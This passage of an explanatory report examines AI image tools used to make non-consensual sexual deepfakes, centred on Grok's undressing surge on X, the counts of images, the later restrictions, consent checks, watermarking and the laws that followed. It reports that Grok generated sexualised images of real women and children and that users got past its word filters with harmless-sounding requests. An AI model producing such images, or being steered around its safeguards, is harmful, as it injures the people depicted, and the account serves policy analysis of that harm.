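The wording of the request is easier to check. A simple filter looks for forbidden words, while a classifier estimates from the whole text whether the user wants something sexual. Word lists miss paraphrases and block innocent requests, such as one for a leaflet on breast cancer. A classifier does better, but it can still fail when the words are harmless and only their combination with a particular photo is abusive.

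A second classifier can detect nudity in the finished picture, however the user worded the request. Underwear and swimwear are harder to judge, because the same picture might be a clothing advertisement or an attack on a colleague. A filter that checks each picture separately can also miss a series of small edits that together undress someone.

Stricter filters annoy honest customers. Suppose a service receives a million editing requests a day and 1% of them are abusive. A filter that catches 95% of the abusive requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the others will block 9,500 abusive requests and 19,800 legitimate ones each day. About two-thirds of the blocked requests are therefore legitimate, and 500 abusive ones still get through. The provider hears complaints from customers who were wrongly blocked, but the people shown in the 500 abusive pictures may not know the pictures exist.

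After a picture is generated, the provider decides who can see it. If only the user can, the picture spreads less, but outsiders can't notice the abuse. If the service publishes it automatically, outsiders can notice the abuse, but the victim is exposed at the same time.

The last safeguard is removal, which usually requires somebody to find the picture and report it. For *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women, still online. Search engines also still showed results with the names of 37 members, although the images might be gone or might never have existed, and a victim can't easily tell which.

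Reporting doesn't always work either. A 2024 audit of X found that images reported as non-consensual nudity were all still up three weeks later, even though X quickly removed images reported as copyright violations.

### Image editing on X

xAI, Grok's maker, is a sister company of X. People can use the chatbot privately in its own app or inside X, or they can tag its account, @Grok, in a public thread. The account then replies in the same thread, where anyone can see the answer.

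The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) describes in detail how Grok's image tools changed during 2025. @Grok began generating images in March and editing them about a month later. In July, xAI switched to a model called Grok Imagine, which was better at preserving the face in the original photo. On 23 and 24 December, it put an "Edit Image" button on pictures on X, including pictures that other people had posted. The button took the user to Grok's website, where they could edit the picture and download it or post it on X.

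Within days, users were asking the chatbot to undress women and children. The companies said they became aware of this on 28 December, and @Grok posted an apology that day for a sexualised image of two young girls.

xAI already had filters on requests and outputs, including classifiers that looked for particular words, and it checked pictures against lists of known child abuse images. According to the companies, "adversarial users" got around the safeguards with harmless-sounding words. That is an ordinary weakness of word filters, and a company releasing an image editor to the users of a social network could have expected it.

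The surge came five months after the new model began reproducing faces more accurately, but soon after the button made editing easier, which suggests that ease mattered more than realism here. The button can't be the whole explanation, though, because the commissioner found that the problem arose mainly through @Grok, which had been able to edit photos since spring. @Grok's public replies also showed other users what the tool would do, so people may have copied what they saw.

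### How many images

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, which took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced between 29 December and 9 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the centre's AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised. Scaling up to all 4.6 million images gives about three million sexualised ones, including an estimated 23,000 of children.

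With a random sample this large, chance could shift the estimate of three million by only about 1%. The estimate for children rests on roughly 100 pictures in the sample, so chance could put it anywhere from about 18,000 to 28,000. Classification errors and the definition of "sexualised" could affect both figures more than chance does. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* adds that the centre did not assess whether the people shown had consented. The three million therefore probably includes a great many synthetic intimate images, but it is not a count of them.

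Two other counts support the scale. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) found that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and conservatively estimated that 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed over 20,000 images, mostly from the last week of December, and found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing.

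### The restrictions

On 8 January, xAI limited image generation through @Grok to paying subscribers and set the account to refuse requests for sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people. It extended the refusals to the other versions of Grok on 14 January. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X publicly promised that @Grok would no longer let anyone, including paying subscribers, edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and that Grok would refuse to generate such images where they were illegal.

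The restrictions seem to have had a substantial effect. When AI Forensics took another sample on 13 and 14 January, close to 10% of the images showed people in minimal clothing, down from 53%. This is the best comparison available because the same group counted the same thing twice, but it doesn't show how much of the drop came from the new filters, the subscription requirement or the possible passing of a fad. X reported a smaller improvement, saying its measures had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok". The commissioner objected that X hadn't given the starting total and that xAI had supplied no figures for the separate app.

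The measures also left gaps. Engadget reported that the separate app was still generating undressed images of real people after 14 January. Reuters found that Grok kept producing sexualised images even when users said the people shown had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content still on the platform.

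### What got through afterwards

The most careful study of Grok covers the period after the restrictions. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) collected about two million public conversations with @Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026. X had refused them research access, so they used ten of their own accounts to view the chatbot's latest replies at random times. Grok generated an image in 51,477 of the conversations, and they could still retrieve the images for 50,041 of these.

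An open-weight AI model examined these conversations and flagged 2,643 in which a user seemed to have explicitly requested a synthetic intimate image and received one. One researcher then reviewed every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of all those examined. In 57 of the confirmed conversations, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Without them, the figure is 2.94%.

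This 3% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 65%. The 65% covers every sexualised image, while the 3% covers only cases in which somebody explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person, so the difference doesn't mean that the restrictions removed 95% of the abuse. The study also left out conversations in which Grok refused to produce a picture, so it doesn't show what share of abusive requests the filters stopped. It found that some abuse continued on every day of the five weeks, well after X had said its chatbot would no longer do this.

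Most of the confirmed requests were for changes to clothing, pose or scene, and three-quarters combined at least two kinds of change. Fontana and colleagues argue that filters for sexual words or nudity will miss many of these requests, because a request to change someone's outfit sounds innocent without the photo and the result. They recommend that platforms judge the whole conversation, including the original photo and earlier edits, before publishing anything.

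About 81% of the people targeted appeared to be women. Private individuals made up 22.7% and celebrities 23.9%. This split is unreliable because the AI model that assigned the roles was correct only 52% of the time in a check. The researchers consider 22.7% conservative because the model probably put some private people in other categories. But it could also have misclassified little-known performers as private people, so the true share could be lower.

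The 1,526 cases came from 839 accounts, and a fifth of the cases came from just nine of them. Closing those nine would have been an easy improvement, though their owners could have opened new ones. Another 669 accounts appeared only once, and together they made up 44% of the cases. By then, only subscribers were supposed to be able to generate pictures this way, so most of these users had presumably given X their payment details, which evidently didn't deter them.

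### Four steps in one

Fontana's team also explains why a chatbot inside a social network differs from earlier tools. Someone who wanted to publish a synthetic nude used to have to find a tool, get a photo of the target, generate the picture in private, and post it somewhere. Each step took some effort, and the maker had time to reconsider between generating the picture and posting it. With @Grok, the tool and usually the photo were already on the platform, and the chatbot published the picture as it answered, so a user could complete the whole process with a one-sentence request.

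Removing the separate step of publishing the picture matters most for humiliation, because the picture can appear directly beneath the woman's own post, where she and her followers are likely to see it. A blackmailer gains much less, because publishing the picture gives up the threat. Grok's private versions would suit a blackmailer better, and xAI's privacy assessment mentioned that someone could use the system to make realistic images for blackmail. The company relied on its safeguards and on limiting what people could do without logging in, and rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk.

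The assessment did not treat @Grok separately. xAI argued that the account only offered another way to reach existing features and post the results. The commissioner replied that posting the results automatically changed the effect on privacy. Fontana's four steps support the commissioner, since a feature can add a great deal of harm without giving the model any new ability.

### The investigations in December 2026

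AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) reports that several countries banned Grok in January. Regulators elsewhere opened investigations, but nearly a year later the two that could impose the largest fines had not decided.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened its investigation of X on 12 January (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. In February it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert, and announced that it would test X and Grok using its own accounts. On 14 October, after X had fixed a fault in its age checks, Ofcom dropped the questions about protecting children from legal pornography so that it could concentrate on illegal content. By early December it had not issued the provisional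 notice required before any penalty.

The European Commission announced on 26 January that it was investigating whether X had assessed the risks of Grok before adding it to the platform, as the Digital Services Act requires of the largest services (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The case was still open on 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026) pointed out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. One had rated the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

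Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, found in June that both companies had broken privacy law by using people's images without valid consent and for a purpose that no reasonable person would consider appropriate. He asked them to suspend Grok Imagine until they could show that the safeguards worked. They refused, but agreed to annual outside audits and regular monitoring. Dufresne cannot fine companies or order them to do anything, and he left the complaint unresolved (Karadeglija, 2026, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*). California and the UK Information Commissioner's Office also opened investigations.

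### Proof of consent

X and xAI told Dufresne that they had no process for checking consent, and that users were primarily responsible for what they generated. He rejected this because the companies collect the photos and run the tool as a business. He accepted that checking consent might be impractical on a general social network, but thought this made it more important to have filters that reliably prevent sexualised deepfakes.

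Some services that copy a voice or a face ask for proof of permission, but the proof they require varies. When Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning services in 2025, four asked the user only to declare, for example by ticking a box, that they had the right to copy the voice. Descript asked for a recording of the speaker reading a consent statement. A recording is harder to fake than a ticked box, but someone could generate it with another voice-cloning tool.

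OpenAI's Sora video app, launched in September 2025, required people to pass a live check before making their likeness available. They had to record themselves moving their head and reading out numbers. They could then choose who was allowed to use the likeness, and withdraw it later. Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, said it got past the check within a day using deepfakes of well-known people. The company profits from such findings, but the weakness is plausible because a live check has to distinguish a real face from the kind of fake it is meant to prevent.

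A live check still stops most casual abuse. A boy with a classmate's photo can't make her read out numbers, and few people would use one deepfake tool to gain access to another. The check works less well against a violent partner, who may be able to force the victim to take part. A service would also need separate permission for sexual videos, because someone who agrees to appear in a friend's joke video hasn't agreed to appear in a sexual one.

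Requiring proof of consent mainly burdens ordinary users. Someone who wants to brighten a family photo can't ask six relatives to record themselves, and a politician won't give a satirist permission. A service can avoid most of this burden by requiring proof only for intimate pictures, or by refusing to make intimate pictures of real people. It can't rely on what users tell it. Few users in Fontana's study claimed to be the person in the picture, but many more would if that claim unlocked the feature.

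### Labels, watermarks and provenance records

If a service generates a picture of a real person, it can mark the picture as artificial. The simplest mark is a visible label, such as a logo in the corner, which anyone can understand but also crop out.

A watermark in the stricter sense is a pattern in the picture's pixels that is too faint to see but that the provider's software can detect. Suppose the pattern encodes 100 bits, each a 0 or a 1. In an unmarked picture, about 50 will match by chance, and the probability of 75 or more matches is about one in 3.5 million. A picture that matches on 75 is therefore almost certainly the provider's. If cropping and compression reduce a marked picture's matches to 60, the evidence is much weaker, because about one unmarked picture in 35 would match on at least that many.

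A provenance record is a note attached to a picture file that lists the tool that made the picture and any later edits. The best-known standard is C2PA, from a coalition of technology and media companies. The software computes a short code from the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can verify the signature, and the check fails if somebody has altered the picture without signing it again. But a screenshot creates a new file without the record, and some platforms discard it on upload. A missing record proves very little, because most genuine photos don't have one either.

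In public posts, these marks can make people less likely to believe a fake and, as the experiments on warnings suggest, reduce some of the damage to a reputation. A reliable watermark could also settle a dispute quickly. Police took 14 weeks to announce that the Pikesville recording was fake. A detector could have identified it within minutes if the tool that made it had marked its output and investigators had known which detector to use.

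Labelling only some fakes can make the rest more convincing. Suppose people see 700 genuine pictures and 300 fakes, all unlabelled, so 30% are fake. If the large services then label 200 of the fakes, 100 of the remaining 800 unlabelled pictures are fake, or 12.5%. A viewer who has learned to look for labels now has more reason to trust an unlabelled picture, and a defamer can make an unlabelled fake with a tool that doesn't add labels.

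Labels don't reduce harm that doesn't depend on people believing a picture is real. When @Grok posted pictures publicly, the request was usually visible in the thread and the chatbot's name was on the reply, which made the source clearer than a watermark would. The women in these pictures were still outraged, even though anyone who looked could tell the pictures were fake.

Marks are even less effective against a private threat. The victim already knows the fake is fake, and the extorter chooses which copy to send and can crop it or use another tool. A mark would help only if the victim expected it to survive and other people to check for it. Even then, the victim in the earlier blackmail example might pay up to $560 over a fake that few people would believe, and a frightened teenager may not think about watermarks at all.

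A hidden watermark may be more useful against extortionists if it contains a code for the account used to make the picture. The police could then ask the provider who used that account, even if the extortionist sent the picture through an encrypted app. This requires the provider to keep records linking pictures to users, which is a privacy risk for everyone else. The records also wouldn't identify an extortionist who signed up with a stolen card.

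None of these measures affects someone who moves to a nudification site or an open-weight model. The table rates each measure only for pictures made with a service that adopts it.

| Design choice | Raises the maker's cost | Lowers belief | Limits spread | Helps identify the offender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified phone number or payment card | Slightly | No | No | Yes, unless the details are false |
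| Limit on images per account | Yes, mainly for extorters | No | Slightly | No |
| Live proof of consent | Yes, greatly for casual users | No | No | Slightly, if the provider keeps failed attempts |
| Filter on wording | Slightly, because users can rephrase | No | No | Yes, if the provider logs refusals |
| Filter on the picture and whole conversation | Yes | No | Yes, if it runs before publication | Yes, if the provider logs refusals |
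| No automatic public posting | Slightly | No | Yes | No |
| Visible label | Hardly, because cropping is easy | Yes, where the label survives | Little | No |
| Hidden watermark with an account code | Slightly | Only if someone runs the detector | Yes, if platforms block marked pictures | Yes, if the provider keeps records |
| Provenance record | Hardly, because a screenshot removes it | Only if it survives and viewers check | Little | Sometimes |
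| Quick removal and blocking of copies | No | No | Yes, once someone reports the picture | Only if the provider keeps the evidence |

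## Laws and pressure on distributors

A company that wants to prevent abuse can build safeguards into its service, but the operators of nudification tools profit from the abuse. Lawmakers can punish people for misusing an image, require platforms to remove it, or restrict who may supply the tools.

| Rule | Extortion | Defamation | Humiliation and intimidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on making the image | Yes, before any threat | Yes | Yes, even if nobody else sees it |
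| Ban on publishing it | Only once the extorter has carried out the threat | Yes | Yes, unless the law covers only realistic fakes |
| Ban on threatening to publish it | Yes | No | Yes, if the threat is meant to frighten |
| Duty to remove it | No, because nobody has posted it yet | Shortens the time it is visible | Shortens the time it is visible |
| Limits on supplying the tool | Yes, if extorters can't find another tool | Same | Same, and probably most for casual users |

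### Publishing and threatening under American law

The main federal law in the United States is the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which the president signed on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without their consent, whether the image is real or a "digital forgery".

When a forgery shows an adult, the prosecutor has to prove that the person didn't consent to its publication and hadn't voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting. The image must not be a matter of public concern, and the publisher must have intended or caused harm, which can be psychological, financial or reputational. When the forgery shows someone under 18, the prosecutor instead has to prove that the publisher meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to sexually arouse someone.

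A fake counts as a digital forgery only if a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not distinguish it from an authentic image. The criminal provisions therefore don't cover a crude montage, however much it humiliates the person in it. The test seems to concern how the picture looks, so a boy who shares a lifelike nude of a classmate could be guilty even if all his friends know it is fake. It is less clear whether he would be guilty if he wrote "AI" across the corner. If the label counts as part of the whole, he may avoid criminal liability, but the privacy claim that Keren-Paz proposes would still apply.

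The picture must also be intimate. The Act takes its definition from a 2022 statute that covers exposed genitals, female nipples and sexual acts. Many of the pictures that Grok's users requested put women in bikinis or underwear, and these would probably fall outside that definition.

This law makes it an offence to threaten to publish a deepfake in order to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress. It can therefore apply to extorters before they have shown the image to anyone but the victim. Making a deepfake and keeping it private is not an offence under this law.

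| Maximum prison term | Publishing a real or fake image | Threatening to publish a real image | Threatening to publish a fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image of an adult | 2 years | 2 years | 18 months |
| Image of a child | 3 years | 3 years | 30 months |

The lower maximum sentence for threats with fakes is hard to justify by what the extorter gains, since a convincing fake in the earlier blackmail example was worth 84% as much as a genuine image that everyone believed. The few months' difference also won't matter much to an extorter abroad who doesn't expect to be caught. Threatening someone with a crude fake may not be an offence under this Act, because publishing it wouldn't be, though ordinary extortion laws still apply.

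### Removal within 48 hours

The Act gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a way for people to request removal. The victim has to sign a written request, say where the image is, state in good faith that it was posted without their consent, and give contact details. The platform must then remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

This duty applies to public sites and apps that mainly host what users post, and to those that publish non-consensual intimate images as a regular part of their business. Email is exempt. The removal provisions don't repeat the realism test, so a victim may be able to get a crude fake removed even when the person who posted it committed no crime. But a new fake made from the same photo isn't an identical copy, so the victim would have to send another request.

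The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, enforces the duty. FOX LA's *FTC chairman urges companies to adhere with Take It Down Act* (2026) lists Meta, TikTok, Snapchat, Reddit and X among the companies that received letters before the deadline. The day after the deadline, the FTC sent warnings to 12 companies that offer nudification tools. Penalties can reach $53,088 per offence, according to the ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*.

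The FTC wrote that it had reason to believe these sites were covered platforms and were breaking the rules. An operator might dispute that its site is a covered platform, because it returns each picture only to the customer who ordered it. Even if the agency is right, the operator could comply by adding a removal form and go on selling nudes. Most of the women in the pictures wouldn't know they had anything to report.

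In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) directed victims to an online complaint form if a platform hadn't acted after 48 hours. Platforms can see from the letters and the form that the agency is watching, but neither shows how many images were removed in time or how many victims had to ask more than once.

### The risk of removing too much

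Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that these images do serious harm, above all to women, but calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship". The worry is understandable, because under the Act a platform can be fined for wrongly leaving a picture up but is immune from liability if it wrongly removes one in good faith. The Act also gives the person who posted the picture no procedure for contesting its removal.

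If a lawful picture is worth $5 to a platform and each valid request it refuses costs $53,088, the platform should remove a picture whenever the chance that the request is valid exceeds about one in 10,600. If the FTC pursued only one refusal in a thousand, the expected penalty would be about $53, and the platform would remove the picture only if that chance exceeded about 9%. Weak enforcement would therefore leave more lawful pictures online, along with more abusive ones.

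One reply is that the law concerns a narrow class of pictures. Few people urgently need to publish a nude of a private person, and a platform can restore a lawful picture later, but nobody can recall a fake after strangers have saved it. This argument is weaker for adult performers, who could lose income from false removal requests, and for news photographs that include nudity.

The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* explains that speech on matters of public concern generally gets more constitutional protection than speech on purely private matters. The Act's crime of publishing an adult's image has an exception for matters of public concern, but its removal duty does not, so the removal duty is probably harder to defend. A quick appeal for the person who posted the image would answer much of this objection without delaying the initial removal.

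### Britain and the European Union

British law covers more of the process. Sharing an intimate deepfake without consent is a crime, and so is threatening to share one, even if the prosecution can't prove that the image exists. Since February 2026, it has also been a crime to create an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The newer offences cover a person who orders a fake from a volunteer on 4chan. They also cover the man in Öhman's example who never shows his video to anyone, though the police are unlikely to learn about him.

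Britain's Online Safety Act also requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, not just respond to victims' complaints. Ofcom's investigation of X relies on these duties. The government promised in December 2025 to ban nudification tools themselves and chose the Crime and Policing Bill to introduce the ban.

A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes that are likely to cause serious harm, and threatening to share them to coerce someone. Governments have until June 2027 to put it into national law. It doesn't require them to punish people who make a deepfake and keep it to themselves.

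The EU has gone further in regulating tools. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to add nudification to the practices banned by the AI Act. The agreement covered systems built for this purpose and those that providers put on the market without reasonable safeguards against it, and set a compliance date of 2 December 2026. The agreement is too recent for there to be any evidence of its effect.

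Medeiros and colleagues point out that American federal law covers people who post deepfake images and the platforms that host them, but not those who share adapters, write guides or sell the tools. They add that even laws against making the images don't deter these suppliers.

### Minnesota's ban on the tool

Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 American state laws on intimate deepfakes. Several criminalise "creation" without clearly defining who counts as the creator. The creator could be the person who typed the request, the operator of the website, the volunteer who trained the adapter or the company that released the model.

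Arkansas's Act 827 addresses developers. Minnesota went furthest, with the country's first ban on nudification technology, but an appeals court put the ban on hold in October while xAI challenges it. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that the district judge who refused to block the law in September did not consider whether xAI was likely to win on free speech grounds. His decision therefore doesn't show whether the ban is constitutional.

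The judge did express sympathy for the state's approach. In his order, quoted in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026), he called the restriction on tools "a direct response to the unique harms" of the technology. He also noted that xAI didn't dispute the state's interest in reducing the number of such images. The company told the appeals court that Grok Imagine has "rigorous protections" against making them, according to MPR News.

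Those protections might not help a provider much under this law. In the earlier example of a service with a million requests a day, a filter that caught 95% of abusive requests still let 500 through. If a court treated each picture as a violation and imposed the maximum of $500,000, the provider would owe $250 million for one day. A provider facing that risk would probably stop editing pictures of people in Minnesota.

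A duty to have reasonable safeguards, like the one the EU negotiators chose, would not penalize a provider whose good filter sometimes fails. But judges would have to decide what is reasonable, and providers would argue about it for years. An outright ban on supplying the tool fits better for a website that advertises undressing women, because its purpose is clear.

Masnick (2026), who criticized the Minnesota law in Techdirt, argues that a badly drafted ban won't help establish a norm of shunning nudification. But shunning requires knowing who the user is, and it works poorly on a boy whose friends enjoy the pictures.

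### After MrDeepfakes closed

MrDeepfakes shut down on 5 May 2025, a week after the House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. In a notice, the site blamed a "critical service provider" that had permanently ended its service. The timing suggests the vote played a part, but nobody has confirmed this.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, measured what happened next on 4chan and two pornography sites that they call A and B. They treated the vote and the closure as a single event because the two were so close together. Their data run from November 2024 to the end of September 2025, including 23 weeks after the vote.

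Counting posts before and after would have been misleading, since pornographic posts of every kind might have become more common. The researchers therefore used the synthetic control method. For each section devoted to fakes, they looked for a weighted average of other sections on the same site that had closely followed it before the vote. They then used the same weights to estimate how many posts the section would have had afterwards if nothing had happened:

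expected posts in week t = w₁Y₁ₜ + w₂Y₂ₜ + … + wₙYₙₜ.

Each Y is the number of posts in one ordinary section that week. The weights w can't be negative and add up to one. Suppose a deepfake section's weekly post count had tracked 60% of one section's count plus 40% of another's. If the first section later had 1,000 posts in a week and the second had 500, the deepfake section would be expected to have 800. If it had 1,100, the estimated effect is 300 extra posts.

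To see whether chance could produce such gaps, the researchers repeated the calculation for each ordinary section as if it had been the one affected. They ranked all the sections by how badly the estimate fitted after the vote compared with before it.

| Section | Average difference in posts per week | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, fakes and deepfakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Site B, AI-generated | +103 | 1st of 51 |
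| Site B, fakes | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Site B, celebrities | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

Site A also gained 111 newly active contributors a week, and Site B's AI section gained 11. The two smaller changes on Site B could easily be due to chance. The 4chan result is less certain than its size suggests, because a section would rank first among ten by chance one time in ten. 4chan had also been offline from 14 to 25 April, so its recovery overlapped with the event. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts on 4chan, 86% asked for synthetic intimate images, mostly of private people such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates.

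The vote and the closure didn't reduce activity on these sites. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro interpret the rises mainly as displacement, in which people who lose one site move to another. That is plausible, since MrDeepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned r/deepfakes. They also cite research on two 2018 American laws against sex trafficking. Two large sex-advertising sites closed within weeks of those laws, and advertising grew on foreign sites within months.

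But displacement seems too small to explain the whole rise. MrDeepfakes had a reported 48,734 posts over seven years, or about 134 a week. Even if every contributor had moved to Site A and kept posting at that rate, they would account for less than a fifth of its 737 extra weekly posts. MrDeepfakes may have been busier near the end, and its typical post may have contained more than Site A's. Still, much of the increase probably came from people who were new to posting deepfakes or had started posting more.

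The study also can't isolate the effect of the Act. On Site A, posts began to exceed the estimate in mid-March, six weeks before the vote and about when British platform duties took effect. Users may also have been anticipating the American law. When the researchers moved the starting date to 16 March, the average gap was 763 posts a week, so the result doesn't depend on the date they chose.

The method also can't rule out better generators as a cause. Open-weight video models spread during 2025 and would have increased posts of deepfakes much more than posts of ordinary pornography. The ordinary sections therefore can't show how many deepfakes people would have posted that summer if Congress had done nothing and MrDeepfakes had stayed open, and the number might have been even higher than it was.

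The data end more than seven months before the removal duty began, so they can't show whether it works. The duty will probably work unevenly across these sites. Site A doesn't appear to honour removal requests, and its hosting records point to Belize. Site B seems to comply and lists over 700 sites, models and publishers whose material it won't host. Posts on 4chan disappear within days, so a request may arrive after the post has gone.

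Some users changed how they share. Medeiros's team found people on 4chan who knew the American law and moved their more extreme images to private groups on Session, an encrypted messaging app, with one of them reasoning that this "isn't technically covered in the law". Another user said that a well-known maker of adapters shared them only by torrent, a way of passing files directly between users' computers, because he was American. The law evidently worried these people enough that they hid their sharing, but they continued it.

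### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai tightened its rules in April 2025 and removed its models of real people that May. It also announced that card payments would pause from 23 May. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro link the April changes to an expected increase in scrutiny, and report that the site turned to cryptocurrency after losing mainstream payment processing.

Users had already prepared for removals. Kamachee and colleagues found a website dedicated to archiving Civitai's models and content so they would survive moderation. In July, the news site 404 Media reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 models of real people to Hugging Face.

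Hawkins's team had counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai at the end of 2024. If that count and the 5,000 on Hugging Face cover similar files, at most about one in seven had reappeared, because Civitai's collection was still growing. The ban therefore looks more effective than the 5,000 alone would suggest. But people probably saved the most popular models first, and others may have circulated privately.

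Medeiros and colleagues also find some evidence that the trade may have moved to 4chan, where mentions of adapters, models and similar resources rose briefly in July and August. Their data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so they don't show how common such mentions were before it. Because the data cover only 22 days of June, monthly totals would also make July look busier even if the daily rate had not changed.

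The ban mainly protects famous people, because the ready-made models depict them. Civitai would protect private people more by removing the models that people have altered to produce explicit images. But people also use those models to make sexual images of fictional characters or of themselves, so removing them would restrict lawful users much more than the ban does.

Hugging Face could make re-uploading harder by screening adapters with a method like the one Suriyakumar and colleagues developed, instead of relying on what uploaders call them. Kamachee's team thinks hosting sites foreseeably make the harm worse when they don't actively look for models designed for abuse. A few sites distribute most of these models, so pressure on those sites can affect thousands of users at once.

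### Payments, app stores, advertising and search

Nudification tools also depend on non-AI services. Customers find the tools through search engines, advertisements and app stores, and pay through card networks. Ding and colleagues report that American state attorneys general have written to payment firms and search engines about their role.

Payment pressure can be powerful because these services have to pay for the graphics cards they run on. Suppose a site earns $100,000 a month, 90% of it from card payments, and spends $30,000 on computing and hosting. If the card networks drop it and one in five of its card customers switches to cryptocurrency, its income falls to $28,000 and it loses money. It may then close for everyone, including extorters willing to pay in cryptocurrency. If one in four switches, it earns $32,500 and can stay open.

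Research that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite suggests that sites often survive payment pressure by turning to cryptocurrency, smaller advertising networks or sales on other platforms. Such pressure also does not affect volunteers who make fakes for free on 4chan.

App stores are easier to police, since two companies control most of the access to phones. Yet Medeiros's team cites an investigation that found more than 100 nudification apps in the Apple and Google stores. Removing them would stop some teenagers, who may not know where else to look, but most of these services also work through a website or chatbot. Refusing their advertisements and ranking them lower in search results also reduces the number of people who come across a tool without already knowing its name.

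These companies can act across borders within days, which courts rarely do. They can also make mistakes without explaining their decisions, under rules that no legislature has voted on. A risk-averse bank may drop a lawful adult site or a sex educator along with the nudification tools, and neither has much chance of appeal. The risk of over-removal is therefore at least as great here as under the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

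### The seizure of 12 websites

On 14 September 2026, Manhattan District Attorney Alvin Bragg announced that his office had seized the domain names of 12 sites selling celebrity deepfakes. According to the office's *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026), the deepfakes depicted about 1,200 people, and the seizure is the largest known of its kind. Most of those depicted were women in public life, including actors, politicians, athletes and activists.

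Lane (2026), in *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites*, reports that the case began when one woman complained after finding images of herself. Prosecutors seized the sites under a state law against disseminating such images and had not charged anyone. District Attorney Bragg acknowledged that many more sites were operating and said he was especially interested in the companies that host the content.

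Seizing a domain takes away a site's address but doesn't delete the videos, and operators who still have copies can put them back under another name. The office said it would watch for this. A site that moves to a new address does lose its search ranking and regular visitors, at least for a while, and buyers may hesitate to give their card details to a business that prosecutors are investigating.

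The seizure doesn't directly help victims of private threats, because someone threatening a partner doesn't need a website that sells celebrity videos. Bragg said his office knew of domestic violence cases in which partners had threatened to release deepfakes (Greig, 2026, *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites*). But he also said some victims hadn't known anything could be done, and publicity about one successful complaint may encourage others to come forward.

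Nobody seems to have published a study like Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's on either the removal duty or the seizure for the period since May 2026. A good one would compare sites subject to American regulators with sites that aren't, and track the same images to see how quickly they disappear and how often they return.
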